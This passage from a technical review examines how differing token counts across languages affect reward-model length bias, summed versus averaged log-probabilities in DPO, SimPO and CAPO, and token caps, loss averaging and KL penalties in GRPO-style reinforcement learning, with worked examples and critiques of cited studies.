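| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 42.2 |

The three trained scorers tended to prefer shorter translations, the two small language models were close to neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred longer ones. Qwen3-8B had the steepest length penalty in the first experiment but no preference in the second. The length effect therefore depends on whether the extra text adds content or only rewords it, and the slope from one kind of test does not predict the slope from the other.

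The differences between languages are mostly too small to interpret. Each language had 66 to 95 pairs for translations from English, so a percentage near 50 has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The two versions in most pairs also differed by fewer than 40 tokens, in passages of roughly 200 to 500 tokens, so any length bias would have had little effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the preference was related to token counts. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of tokens in the translations by the number in the source texts. For translations from English, this ratio is the token premium. They calculated its correlation with the preference for shorter versions across the ten languages, separately for each of the six scorers and both directions of translation. Only one of the 12 correlations was nominally significant, for CometKiwi on translations into English (r = 0.686,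 p = 0.028), and the corresponding rank correlation was not significant. Even if no relationship exists, 12 independent tests have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one nominally significant result.

The researchers correctly conclude that they found no consistent relationship, but their test could have missed a moderate one. With ten languages, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant. For translations from English, all six rank correlations were positive, from 0.006 to 0.49, so the scorers tended to prefer shorter versions slightly more often in languages with higher ratios. These six results are not independent, because the scorers judged the same pairs. A token effect should also have made Gemini 2.5 Flash favour longer versions more strongly in those languages, but its correlation was almost zero.

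Even a clear relationship would not have shown that the tokenizer was responsible, because the ratio depends on both wording and tokenization. Serval's French premiums, for instance, came partly from longer wording and partly from the tokenizer. A scorer affected only by the number of characters or words could still produce scores that correlate with the ratio. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the ratio with MetricX-24's tokenizer for every scorer, although the Llama, Qwen and Gemini models split text differently. A better test would calculate the ratio with each scorer's own tokenizer and compare scorers on the same language, where the wording is identical and only the number of tokens changes.

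## Summed and averaged log-probabilities in direct preference training

Direct methods such as DPO use a fixed formula to turn the policy's log-probabilities into an implicit reward, and this formula partly determines how tokenization affects the reward. Some formulas sum the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, while others average them. If a tokenizer splits a text into three times as many tokens without changing its total log-probability, the sum stays the same but the average shrinks to a third of its magnitude.

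### Three implicit rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, its implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The difference in brackets is the log-ratio of the response, which is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

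Length-normalized DPO divides this sum by the number of tokens, |y|. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, write it as

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also take an average but drop the reference model:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

All three methods put the difference between the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. SimPO first subtracts a target margin, γ:

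loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − γ)

SimPO therefore keeps making large updates until the preferred response's score exceeds the other's by more than γ. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Ahrabian and colleagues tried β values from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for the length-normalized version. The averaging methods need a larger β because an average over many tokens is much smaller in magnitude than the sum.

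### Why developers average

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so a longer response usually has a lower total. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Meng and colleagues used, preferred responses average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. If each token had a log-probability of −1 nat, the total for a typical preferred response would be 34 nats lower than for a typical rejected one. If the reward were the plain sum, training would have to make long text more probable in general to overcome this difference.

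Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division by length from SimPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, below DPO's 15.1 per cent. The policy trained without averaging wrote long, repetitive text. It also gave the rejected response the higher reward when the preferred one was shorter.

DPO also uses a sum, but it starts without this handicap because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero regardless of response length. After training, the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. This correlation does not predict how long a policy's responses are, since the DPO policies' responses were about as long as those of the SimPO policies, or slightly shorter.

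Ahrabian and colleagues give another reason to average. They argue that the reference model offsets some of the effect of length, but that the variance of DPO's reward still grows with length. Suppose the log-ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 0.71 over 50 tokens and 1.22 over 150, so long responses get larger rewards and penalties by chance alone. The average varies more for short responses, with a standard deviation of 0.014 over 50 tokens and 0.008 over 150. Under this assumption, only dividing the sum by the square root of the length would make the spread equal.

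They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on safety and helpfulness data and compared each method at its best settings. The DPO policy averaged 119.8 tokens per response. Length-normalized DPO produced responses 15.9 per cent shorter and SimPO 22.9 per cent shorter, and a separate reward model scored all three policies about equally. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) also compared all three methods, and only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses length-normalized DPO because length alone would otherwise be enough to separate preferred from rejected responses in 447 preference pairs about style.

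Even with averaging, a policy can learn to write longer responses if the preferred responses have a style that takes more text. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) applied length-normalized DPO to a small mathematics model, with preferred solutions from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a tiny model. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard problems, accuracy rose from 59.4 to 66.0 per cent with a limit of about 128,000 tokens, but fell from 57.2 to 52.3 per cent with half that limit. The solutions probably became longer, so more of them reached the limit, although the two evaluations also differed in a technical setting.

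### What splitting a text does to the sum and the average

The sum over tokens is the log-probability of the whole response. This follows from the chain rule of probability, in which each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the word "passport" a probability of 0.01. If the word is a single token, its log-probability is −4.605 nats. Another tokenizer might split it into "pass", with a probability of 0.0125, and "port", with a probability of 0.8 after "pass". The product is again 0.01, so the two log-probabilities, −4.382 and −0.223, still add up to −4.605. But their average is −2.303 per token, half the single-token value.

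The summed log-probability of a text depends only on the probability the model assigns to it. The average also depends on the number of tokens, and it moves closer to zero when the same text is split into more tokens with the sum unchanged. If a text and its translation have the same summed log-probability, a token premium of 3 (three times as many tokens in the translation) leaves DPO's sum unchanged but divides the averages in length-normalized DPO and SimPO by three.

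### One preference pair in two languages

Suppose the policy assigns log-probabilities of −60 nats to the preferred answer and −75 to the rejected one, and the reference model assigns −65 and −70. Both answers have 50 tokens in English. In a language with a tokenization premium of 3, each has 150 tokens but the same total log-probabilities.

For SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1, the English average log-probabilities are −1.2 and −1.5. Multiplying their difference of 0.3 by β gives a reward difference of 0.6. In translation, the averages are −0.4 and −0.5, so the reward difference is 0.2. Subtracting γ gives −0.4 in English and −0.8 in translation, for losses of 0.91 and 1.17.

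The gradient weight in the table is the rate at which the loss falls for each nat of log-probability the preferred answer gains. For SimPO it is (β / |y|) × σ(γ − reward difference), or 0.04 × 0.60 in English and 0.013 × 0.69 in translation. With a β of 5, length-normalized DPO matches DPO exactly at 50 tokens.

| | Reward difference, English | Reward difference, premium 3 | Loss, English | Loss, premium 3 | Gradient weight, English | Gradient weight, premium 3 |
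|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.17 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

DPO gives each nat of log-probability the same weight in both languages. The methods that average over tokens give it less weight in the language that needs more tokens, by a factor of 1.9 for length-normalized DPO and 2.6 for SimPO.

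The translated pair does not necessarily change the model less, because the gradient weight applies to every token's log-probability and the translation has three times as many tokens. Summed over the preferred answer, SimPO's weights total 1.2 in English and 1.4 in translation, while DPO's total 1.3 and 4.0. If all tokens affected the model's parameters equally and in the same direction, SimPO would change the model almost equally in both languages, and DPO would change it about three times as much in translation. In practice, a token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost no gradient, and the later pieces of a split word are often this predictable. The real difference between the languages therefore probably lies between the per-token difference and the summed one.

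SimPO also sets a target margin, γ. For the reward difference to reach γ = 1, the preferred answer must lead by 25 nats in English but by 75 in translation, even though the content is the same. Length-normalized DPO has no fixed target. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that it resembles SimPO with a separate margin for each pair, based on the difference between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two answers. A token premium shrinks both that difference and the policy's own.

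If both answers have the same premium, averaging changes the size of the reward difference but not its sign. Unequal premiums can reverse the sign. Suppose the rejected answer uses rarer words and has a premium of 4, which gives it 200 tokens. Its average log-probability is then −75/200, or −0.375, which is higher than the preferred answer's −0.4. SimPO therefore gives the rejected answer the higher reward, although the policy assigns that answer as a whole a much lower probability.

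A developer could compensate by raising β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets β for a length-normalized method by multiplying an ordinary DPO value of 0.05 by the median response length. For one dataset with a median of 364.5 tokens, this gives 18.2, which makes the length-normalized reward equal the DPO reward for responses of that length. At a premium of 3, however, the translation of such a response would have about 1,094 tokens and get only a third of the DPO reward for the same log-ratio.

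Calculating the median separately for each language would largely remove this difference. For SimPO, the equivalent is to multiply β by the premium. In the example, a β of 6 for the translated pair restores the English reward difference of 0.6, the loss of 0.91 and the gradient weight of 0.024. This correction follows from the formula if the totals in nats are equal, but its effect on a trained policy is untested. It would not help with a separate reward model, whose scores need other corrections.

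### Whether equal content has equal nats

The equality could fail because splitting a text more finely changes its total log-probability, or because one language is less predictable to the model than another.

Lesci and colleagues studied how splitting a string into several tokens affects the probability a model gives it. They proved that a perfect model would give a string the same probability with any tokenizer. To measure how far real models depart from this, they compared the last strings added to a vocabulary with the first ones left out. These strings are much alike, except that only the added ones have their own token, so the difference in their average log-probability at the cut-off is a good estimate of the effect of having one.

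The factor of 2.7 found in models with 850 million parameters is about 1 nat. In models with fewer than 100 million, the advantage reached 2.88 nats, a factor of about 17, and it grew during training. If "passport" lost 1 nat when split, its total would fall from −4.6 to −5.6. The sum would then be slightly too low for the split word, but the average, at −2.8, would still be much closer to zero than −4.6. We can't estimate a translation's total by subtracting 1 nat for every split word, because the measurements concern strings near the cut-off.

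Part of this error cancels in DPO. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical and use the same tokenizer, so they assign equally low probabilities to split words. In SimPO, the error cancels only to the extent that both responses have the same number of split words and lose the same amount of log-probability on each.

A comparison between languages needs another measure. Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed information parity in 2024, which compares a model's negative log-likelihood for a text in English with its value for the translation:

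information parity = nats for the English text / nats for the text in language A

A parity of 1 means that a text has the same total log-probability, in nats, as its English version. Researchers use parity to compare how well models handle different languages, and it should be below 1 for a language the model knows poorly. Suppose the parity is 0.7 and the token premium is 3. The summed log-probability is then 1/0.7, or 1.43, times the English sum, and the average per token is 1.43/3, or 0.48, times the English average, so neither summing nor averaging treats the two languages alike. If the parity were 1/3, the averages would be equal, but the sums would differ by a factor of three.

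Zhou and colleagues' totals for URM-Llama-3.1-8B give Hebrew a parity of 0.38, while the averages per token are almost equal. This would favour averaging, at least for Hebrew, but the evidence is weak because the totals are implausibly high.

Information parity can also mislead if training changes the model's English log-probabilities. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) adapts models to single languages and notes that parity looks artificially high when a model gets worse at English, so it takes the English values from a separate English model. Preference training could cause the same problem, since it also changes the policy's English log-probabilities.

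Even an accurate parity for whole texts would not be enough, because preference training uses differences between responses. A model might need 40 per cent more nats for Hindi than for English and still separate a good answer from a bad one by 15 nats in both languages. Or it might model Hindi so poorly that it barely separates them. The relevant quantity for SimPO is the ratio of these differences between the two languages, and for DPO it is how far training moves each response's log-probability from the reference model's.

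In the example, the policy had raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, in both languages. If training instead changed every token's log-probability by the same amount, each translated answer's total would change by 15 nats. DPO's reward difference for the translated pair would rise from 1 to 3, and its gradient weight would fall from 0.027 to 0.005. The translated pair would then soon contribute little to DPO training compared with other pairs. Length-normalized DPO would give both languages the same reward difference.

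Tokens in the preferred response are unlikely to change equally, because the log-probability of a predictable token can rise only slightly. The piece "port", with a probability of 0.8, can gain at most 0.22 nats, and an answer with a total log-probability of −65 nats can gain at most 65, however many tokens it has. The log-probability of the rejected response can fall with no comparable limit. Recording the total log-ratios of translated preference pairs during training would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

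### CAPO

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) argue in *CAPO* that tokenization distorts DPO across languages. They write that for similar content, DPO's reward difference will be larger in English than in Nepali, which biases training towards languages with fewer tokens or higher log-probabilities per token. They also reject SimPO's averaging, arguing that it unfairly penalises languages with longer token sequences.

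The paper's objection to averaging agrees with the calculation above, if "penalises" means a smaller reward difference and a higher loss. Its claim about DPO does not follow from token counts. The DPO difference is the same in both languages if the total change in nats is equal, and larger in Nepali if the change per token is equal. A smaller difference in Nepali is plausible if the model understands the language poorly, but then the tokenizer is not the direct cause. The training data for CAPO contains no Nepali, and the paper reports no measurement of the example.

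CAPO uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a ratio:

loss = −log σ(β × [log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)] + α × log π(preferred) / log π(rejected))

with β = 0.1 and α = 2. The ratio has one useful property. If a language multiplies both totals by the same factor, the ratio stays the same, so it does not depend on whether equal content has equal nats. The other term in the formula still does.

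Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as increasing when the model clearly favours the preferred response, but the ratio as printed decreases, because both log-probabilities are negative. If the totals are −60 for the preferred response and −75 for the rejected one, the ratio is 0.80. If the preferred response's total rises to −50, the ratio falls to 0.67. The inverse ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.50, as the text describes. The formula may therefore be a misprint, and one would have to check the researchers' released code to see which version they used in training.

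If they used the printed version, the added term works against the rest of the loss. When the rejected response's log-probability totals −75 nats, each nat the preferred response gains adds 0.1 through the difference and subtracts 2/75, or 0.027, through the ratio. When that total is between −20 and 0 nats, the ratio has the stronger effect, so training would make the preferred response less probable. A fluent translation of a single sentence could fall in that range.

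Inverted or not, the ratio stays near 1 when the two responses are about equally probable, so it adds roughly 2 to every such pair. This lowers the loss for two equally probable responses from 0.69 to 0.13. The lower training loss that the paper reports for CAPO therefore comes partly from the formula itself and is weak evidence of how well the policy has learned. The added constant also acts like a negative target margin, cutting the gradient weight for an equally probable pair to about a quarter of its usual value.

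The researchers built their training data from machine translations that human editors had corrected. In each preference pair, the corrected version was the preferred response and the raw translation was the rejected one. They used 100 pairs for each of eight directions, from English into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass through these 800 pairs with a batch size of 16, which amounts to only 50 updates.

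They then tested the policies on a multilingual version of MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 Turbo rates answers to conversational prompts from 1 to 10. The six languages other than English were Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Spanish.

| | Before training | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| Average of the six other languages | 6.90 | 6.91 | 7.03 | 7.29 |
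| Average of all seven | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO has the highest average score, and SimPO's average is below the untrained model's. But SimPO's low average comes entirely from English. In the other six languages, it scored slightly higher than DPO. If averaging log-probabilities had harmed languages in proportion to their token counts, English should have been harmed least, since its token premium is 1 by definition.

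The results are also too uncertain to support the opposite conclusion. Each language had only 80 prompts, and Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench does not distinguish well between training methods. Languages such as Chinese and French also have modest premiums with Llama 3's tokenizer, so any effect of token counts would be small.

The comparison with SimPO may also have been unfair. The paper reports only one β, 0.1. If the SimPO run also used this value, its β was a twentieth of the lowest value that Meng and colleagues recommend, and the English reward difference in the example would be 0.03 instead of 0.6. The target margin would then exceed almost any reward difference between the responses.

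The experiment also does not isolate the effect of tokenization. CAPO sums log-probabilities instead of averaging them as SimPO does, omits the target margin and adds the ratio, and any of these differences could explain the scores. A cleaner test would train SimPO twice on the same translated preference pairs, once with a single β and once with β multiplied by each language's token premium. If token counts cause the harm, the second policy should improve most over the first in languages such as Khmer and hardly at all in Chinese.

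## Limits and averages counted in tokens during reinforcement learning

In PPO and GRPO, developers limit the length of the policy's answers in tokens, which can leave room for less content in some languages than in others, even if the reward model has no length bias. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, set a maximum of 1,024 tokens. In a language with a premium of 3, that is enough for the content of about 341 English tokens. With Llama 3's tokenizer and the premiums Serval measured, the same limit is enough for the content of about 650 English tokens in French, 390 in Hindi and 120 in Khmer.

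Unlike a reward model's score, a length cap is defined in tokens and counts each one equally in every language. How often answers reach the cap and how the policy adapts to it remain uncertain.

### Truncated answers

Much reinforcement learning now uses mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers, so a simple program can replace the reward model. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the cap cuts off an answer before it reaches the result, it earns 0 even if the reasoning was sound. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used this rule deliberately to make reasoning models more concise:

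reward = 1 if the answer is correct and has at most L tokens, otherwise 0

Training DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics with the cap L set to 4,000 tokens shortened its average response across five benchmarks from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens. Its accuracy rose slightly on all five. On AIME 2024, an American competition, it went from 55.4 to 55.6 per cent. A model can therefore adapt to a tight cap without becoming less accurate.

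The cap made training harder. At the start, all 16 responses to nearly half of the prompts earned zero reward, mostly because they were too long. When all responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages in GRPO are zero, so they provide no training signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues discarded prompts on which every response failed or every response succeeded, and drew new ones until the batch was full.

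They did not compare languages, but in a multilingual run, a premium of 3 could raise the trained model's average from 2,405 tokens to 7,215, far above the cap. More prompts in that language would then produce only zeros, and discarding them would shift the batch towards languages with lower premiums, even if the developer had chosen an equal mix.

When only some responses in a group fit within the token cap, the cap favours shorter responses. If one response out of 16 is correct and short enough, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each successful response when half of them succeed. This would push answers in languages with high premiums to be shorter, counteracting a reward model that favours length and reinforcing one that penalises it.

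Token caps still affect current models. In *GlyphBench* (2026), 22.6 per cent of a model's responses to a set of reasoning problems reached a cap of about 32,000 tokens before reinforcement learning, and 6.5 per cent reached it afterwards. The average response shrank from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens. The paper does not break these figures down by language.

### Gradual penalties

Some developers start penalizing length before the cap. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds this penalty to the reward:

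- 0 for up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − length) / 4,096 between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1 above 20,480 tokens

Before the penalty, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1. A correct English answer of 6,500 tokens keeps its full reward. At a premium of 3, its translation has 19,500 tokens, so the penalty is −0.76 and the total reward only 0.24. Between the two thresholds, every extra token lowers the reward by 1/4,096 in any language, so a passage of 100 English tokens would lower it by 0.024 in English and 0.073 in translation. The argument about reward models has to assume this same equal slope per token.

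Another option is to mask truncated answers, leaving them out of the loss. In experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, *DAPO* found that masking raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 per cent. Adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41 per cent. These changes were added one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order. Masking avoids penalizing a correct answer for its length, but the policy then learns only from answers that fit, which in a language with a high premium are those with less content.

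The shape of the penalty may matter less than where it starts. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared simple truncation with several more elaborate penalties, using their improved training procedure for each. Some penalties gave shorter responses and others more accurate ones, but none achieved a better overall trade-off between length and accuracy than truncation.

### Truncation measured by language

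The best evidence on how token caps affect different languages comes from tests of already trained models. In *Mind the Cap*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 250 grade-school mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili. They asked the models to reason in the language of the problem and counted truncated answers as wrong. They then multiplied each cap by the language's token premium and measured how much accuracy improved.

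The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. Gains are in percentage points.

| | German | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium | 1.56 | 2.55 | 1.94 |
| Cap at which scaling helped most | 192 | 256 | 128 |
| Accuracy at that cap | 16.1% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| Gain from scaling that cap | 34.2 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Gain from scaling a cap of 512 | 2.25 | 8.85 | 0.25 |
| Gain from scaling a cap of 1,024 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

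In Thai, raising the cap from 256 to 652 tokens lifted accuracy from 6.2 to 45.1 per cent. Almost all correct answers appeared within 1,024 tokens, so scaling a cap of that size made no difference. Accuracy levelled off at 79.0 per cent in German, 47.1 per cent in Thai and 33.7 per cent in Swahili, so the remaining gaps between languages have another cause. Peak gains were similar when new responses were generated under each cap, at 34.7 points in German, 38.6 in Thai and 13.7 in Swahili.

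Llama gained at most 8.4 points in German, 2.3 in Thai and 18.2 in Swahili. It often failed to give a usable final answer in German or Thai at any length, and a larger cap cannot fix that.

The premium overstates how much tighter a cap is in practice, because a policy's answers in other languages are not translations of its English ones. Swahili has a higher premium than German, but Qwen's median Swahili answer appeared after 206 tokens and its median German answer after 270. For both models and all three languages, responses were longer than the English ones by less than the premium. Goyal and Ray caution that these responses also differed in content and correctness, so their lengths don't reliably measure how many tokens a language needs.

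A training run with the same caps would start with similar rewards. If responses succeeded independently, a group of eight would have a 60 per cent chance of containing no correct answer at 6.2 per cent accuracy, and a 1 per cent chance at 45.1 per cent accuracy. The second chance would actually be higher because some problems are much harder than others, but a cap of 256 tokens would still leave far more Thai prompts without a learning signal.

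The critical range is higher for harder problems. Before training with the 4,000-token cap, DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 13,241 tokens per response on AIME 2024. Responses of that length fit under a cap of 16,384 tokens, but in Thai, at a premium of 2.55, they would take about 33,800.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek. Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, and they conclude that the same token cap is about 2.4 times tighter in Greek. That figure compares tokens per word, so the exact difference also depends on how many words each language needs to say the same thing. They report reasoning length in words to make the comparison fairer.

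A policy could also avoid the cap by reasoning in English. In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on multilingual mathematics. The reward depended on correctness and format, but not on the language used. On a multilingual benchmark, the share of Chinese problems that the model answered correctly in Chinese fell from 21.0 to 0.7 per cent, while its accuracy in English rose from 28.2 to 30.9 per cent.

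Token counts probably don't explain this switch, since Chinese has a premium of only 1.03 with the tokenizer of Qwen3, a later model in the family. A more likely reason is that the model reasons better in English. Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause such a switch. A model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had first taught to reason in Greek still did so about 98 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy.

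No published study appears to report truncation rates by language during reinforcement learning. Response lengths alone would be a poor substitute. In a pilot experiment by Fan and colleagues, responses grew much longer when training included hints in the language of the problem, but most of the added text was repetition.

### Averaging the loss

Training combines the losses of all tokens into one number, and the method of averaging determines how much each answer counts. Original GRPO averages within each answer first, so in a batch with one answer of 300 tokens and one of 900, each answer has half the weight. Averaging over all 1,200 tokens instead gives the short answer 25 per cent and the long one 75 per cent.

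Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that averaging within each answer creates a length bias of its own. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −1/300 in a 300-token answer but only −1/900 in a 900-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less, so wrong answers can keep getting longer. Among correct answers, training reinforces each token of the shorter ones more strongly.

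Dr. GRPO, the alternative proposed by Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides by a constant such as the maximum length instead of by the length of each answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter than GRPO did, with similar accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found division by answer length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it.

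A token premium matters for this bias when a batch mixes languages, but it does not strengthen the bias within one language. For example, a token in a 200-token wrong answer has 1.5 times the weight of a token in a 300-token wrong answer, and this ratio stays the same if both answers triple in length.

*DAPO* averages over all tokens for a related reason. When every answer has the same total weight, each token of good reasoning in a long answer has little influence, and gibberish or repetition there gets too little punishment. This change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41 to 42 per cent, but the researchers report that it made training more stable.

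*DAPO*'s formula averages over the tokens of all responses to one prompt, not over the whole batch, which matters for multilingual training. The table uses two hypothetical prompts, one in English with 300-token answers and one in another language with 900-token answers.

| Rule | Weight of the English answers | Weight of the longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer (original GRPO) | 50% | 50% |
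| Average over all answers to the same prompt (*DAPO*'s formula) | 50% | 50% |
| Average over the whole batch | 25% | 75% |
| Divide by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 25% | 75% |

As with sums and averages in DPO and SimPO, a weight of 75 per cent does not necessarily mean three times the influence. If splitting the text more finely leaves the answer's total log-probability unchanged, 900 tokens together contribute as much as 300. Dr. GRPO would then treat the two languages equally, and original GRPO would give the longer answers a third as much influence as the shorter ones. If every token contributed equally instead, original GRPO would treat the languages equally, and Dr. GRPO would give the longer answers three times as much influence.

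PPO and GRPO also apply their limit on probability changes to each token separately. With a limit of 20 per cent, a round of updates can make a one-token word about 1.2 times as probable, but it can make a three-token word about 1.73 (1.2³) times as probable. The difference is usually smaller in practice, because the later tokens of a word are often already predictable.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses fail or nearly all succeed, and a tight token cap could cause many responses to fail in a language with a high premium. Removing the division may change this weighting only modestly. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent received 17.0 per cent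 of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO.

### The KL penalty

For whole answers, the KL penalty averages the same log-ratio between policy and reference model that DPO uses, over answers sampled from the policy. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens but, as in DPO, it need not grow with the token premium. If the policy gives an answer a log-probability 12 nats higher than the reference model does, the log-ratio is 12 whether the tokenizer splits the answer into 300 tokens or 900. With β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.48 in both cases.

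The average per token shrinks from 0.04 nats to 0.013. If a developer subtracted this average from the reward, the same overall change would be penalised only a third as much in the language with more tokens, and the policy could drift further from the reference model in that language. If training instead changed every token's log-probability equally, the average would stay at 0.04 nats and the sum would triple to 36 nats. Answers that are longer because they add content also have larger sums, since the policy and the reference model can differ on the additional text.

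The original GRPO averages the KL penalty and the advantage term together over each answer's tokens, so a higher token count shrinks both terms by the same factor and does not change the balance between them. Token count can change that balance when a training system averages the penalty but not the reward.

Many recent reasoning systems avoid the question by removing the penalty. *DAPO* omits it because a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point. Liu, Chen and colleagues add that a program that checks answers stays reliable when the policy changes, whereas a learned reward model may not.

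### Training in eleven languages

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of GRPO outside English, *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, on 62 kinds of automatically generated puzzles and mathematics problems. Most runs used one of 11 languages, and one run per setting mixed all 11. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt.

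The researchers limited responses to 16,384 tokens and masked longer ones. They used *DAPO*'s form of loss, without a KL penalty or division by the group's standard deviation. A correct answer could also receive a bonus for reasoning in a chosen language, either English or the language of the prompt.

The table gives the average accuracy gain over the original models, in percentage points, when the bonus was for reasoning in English. The test problems were new but of the same kinds as the training problems.

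| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English | Trained in all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| German | 26.4 | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Japanese | 26.8 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| Russian | 26.9 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 23.1 |
| Spanish | 27.5 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| Thai | 28.6 | 22.6 | 24.4 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
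| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

Swahili, Telugu and Bengali gained the most from training in the same language, so the training rules clearly did not prevent learning in languages with little training text. But this is weak evidence about response caps, because after training in a single language with this bonus, the models reasoned in English in about 91 per cent of responses to prompts in that language. Most of the text they produced therefore had no token premium. Models that started with low accuracy in a language also had more room to improve. On kinds of problems absent from training, Swahili gained 7.4 points and English gained 9.1.

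Runs that rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language are more informative, because the tokenization premium did apply to their responses. These runs scored 1.3 to 4.1 points lower than the runs with English reasoning, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German.

A cap counted in tokens could contribute to the large gaps that Dobler and colleagues single out in three languages, but so could weaker reasoning in languages with little training text. Thai is not among the three, although Goyal and Ray measured a higher tokenization premium for Thai than for Swahili with Qwen3's tokenizer.

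The study did not isolate the effect of tokenization. The researchers varied the model, the prompt language and the reasoning language while keeping the training method fixed. They did not change the tokenizer, scale the cap by the premium or compare ways of averaging the loss. The main results cover accuracy and the language of reasoning but not response lengths or truncation rates by language, so they cannot show how many responses masking removed.

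Some models also lost abilities that the training did not cover. When trained with the bonus for English reasoning, the three already post-trained Qwen3 models lost 12.0 to 15.7 points on hard mathematics in the language of training. Losses across the tested languages were generally much smaller after training on English prompts. Dobler and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty might have reduced these losses but could also have limited the gains. If developers reintroduce the penalty for this reason, whether they sum or average it over tokens will again affect how far the policy can move in each language.

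## Correcting rewards for length in several languages

The effect of a token cap on a given answer is simple arithmetic, but a correction to a reward model's scores requires an estimate of its length bias. The simplest correction subtracts a penalty proportional to length:

corrected score = score − α × length

The unit used to measure length matters little in English, but in other languages a length penalty in the wrong unit can remove the original bias but create a new one.

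### A penalty in the wrong unit

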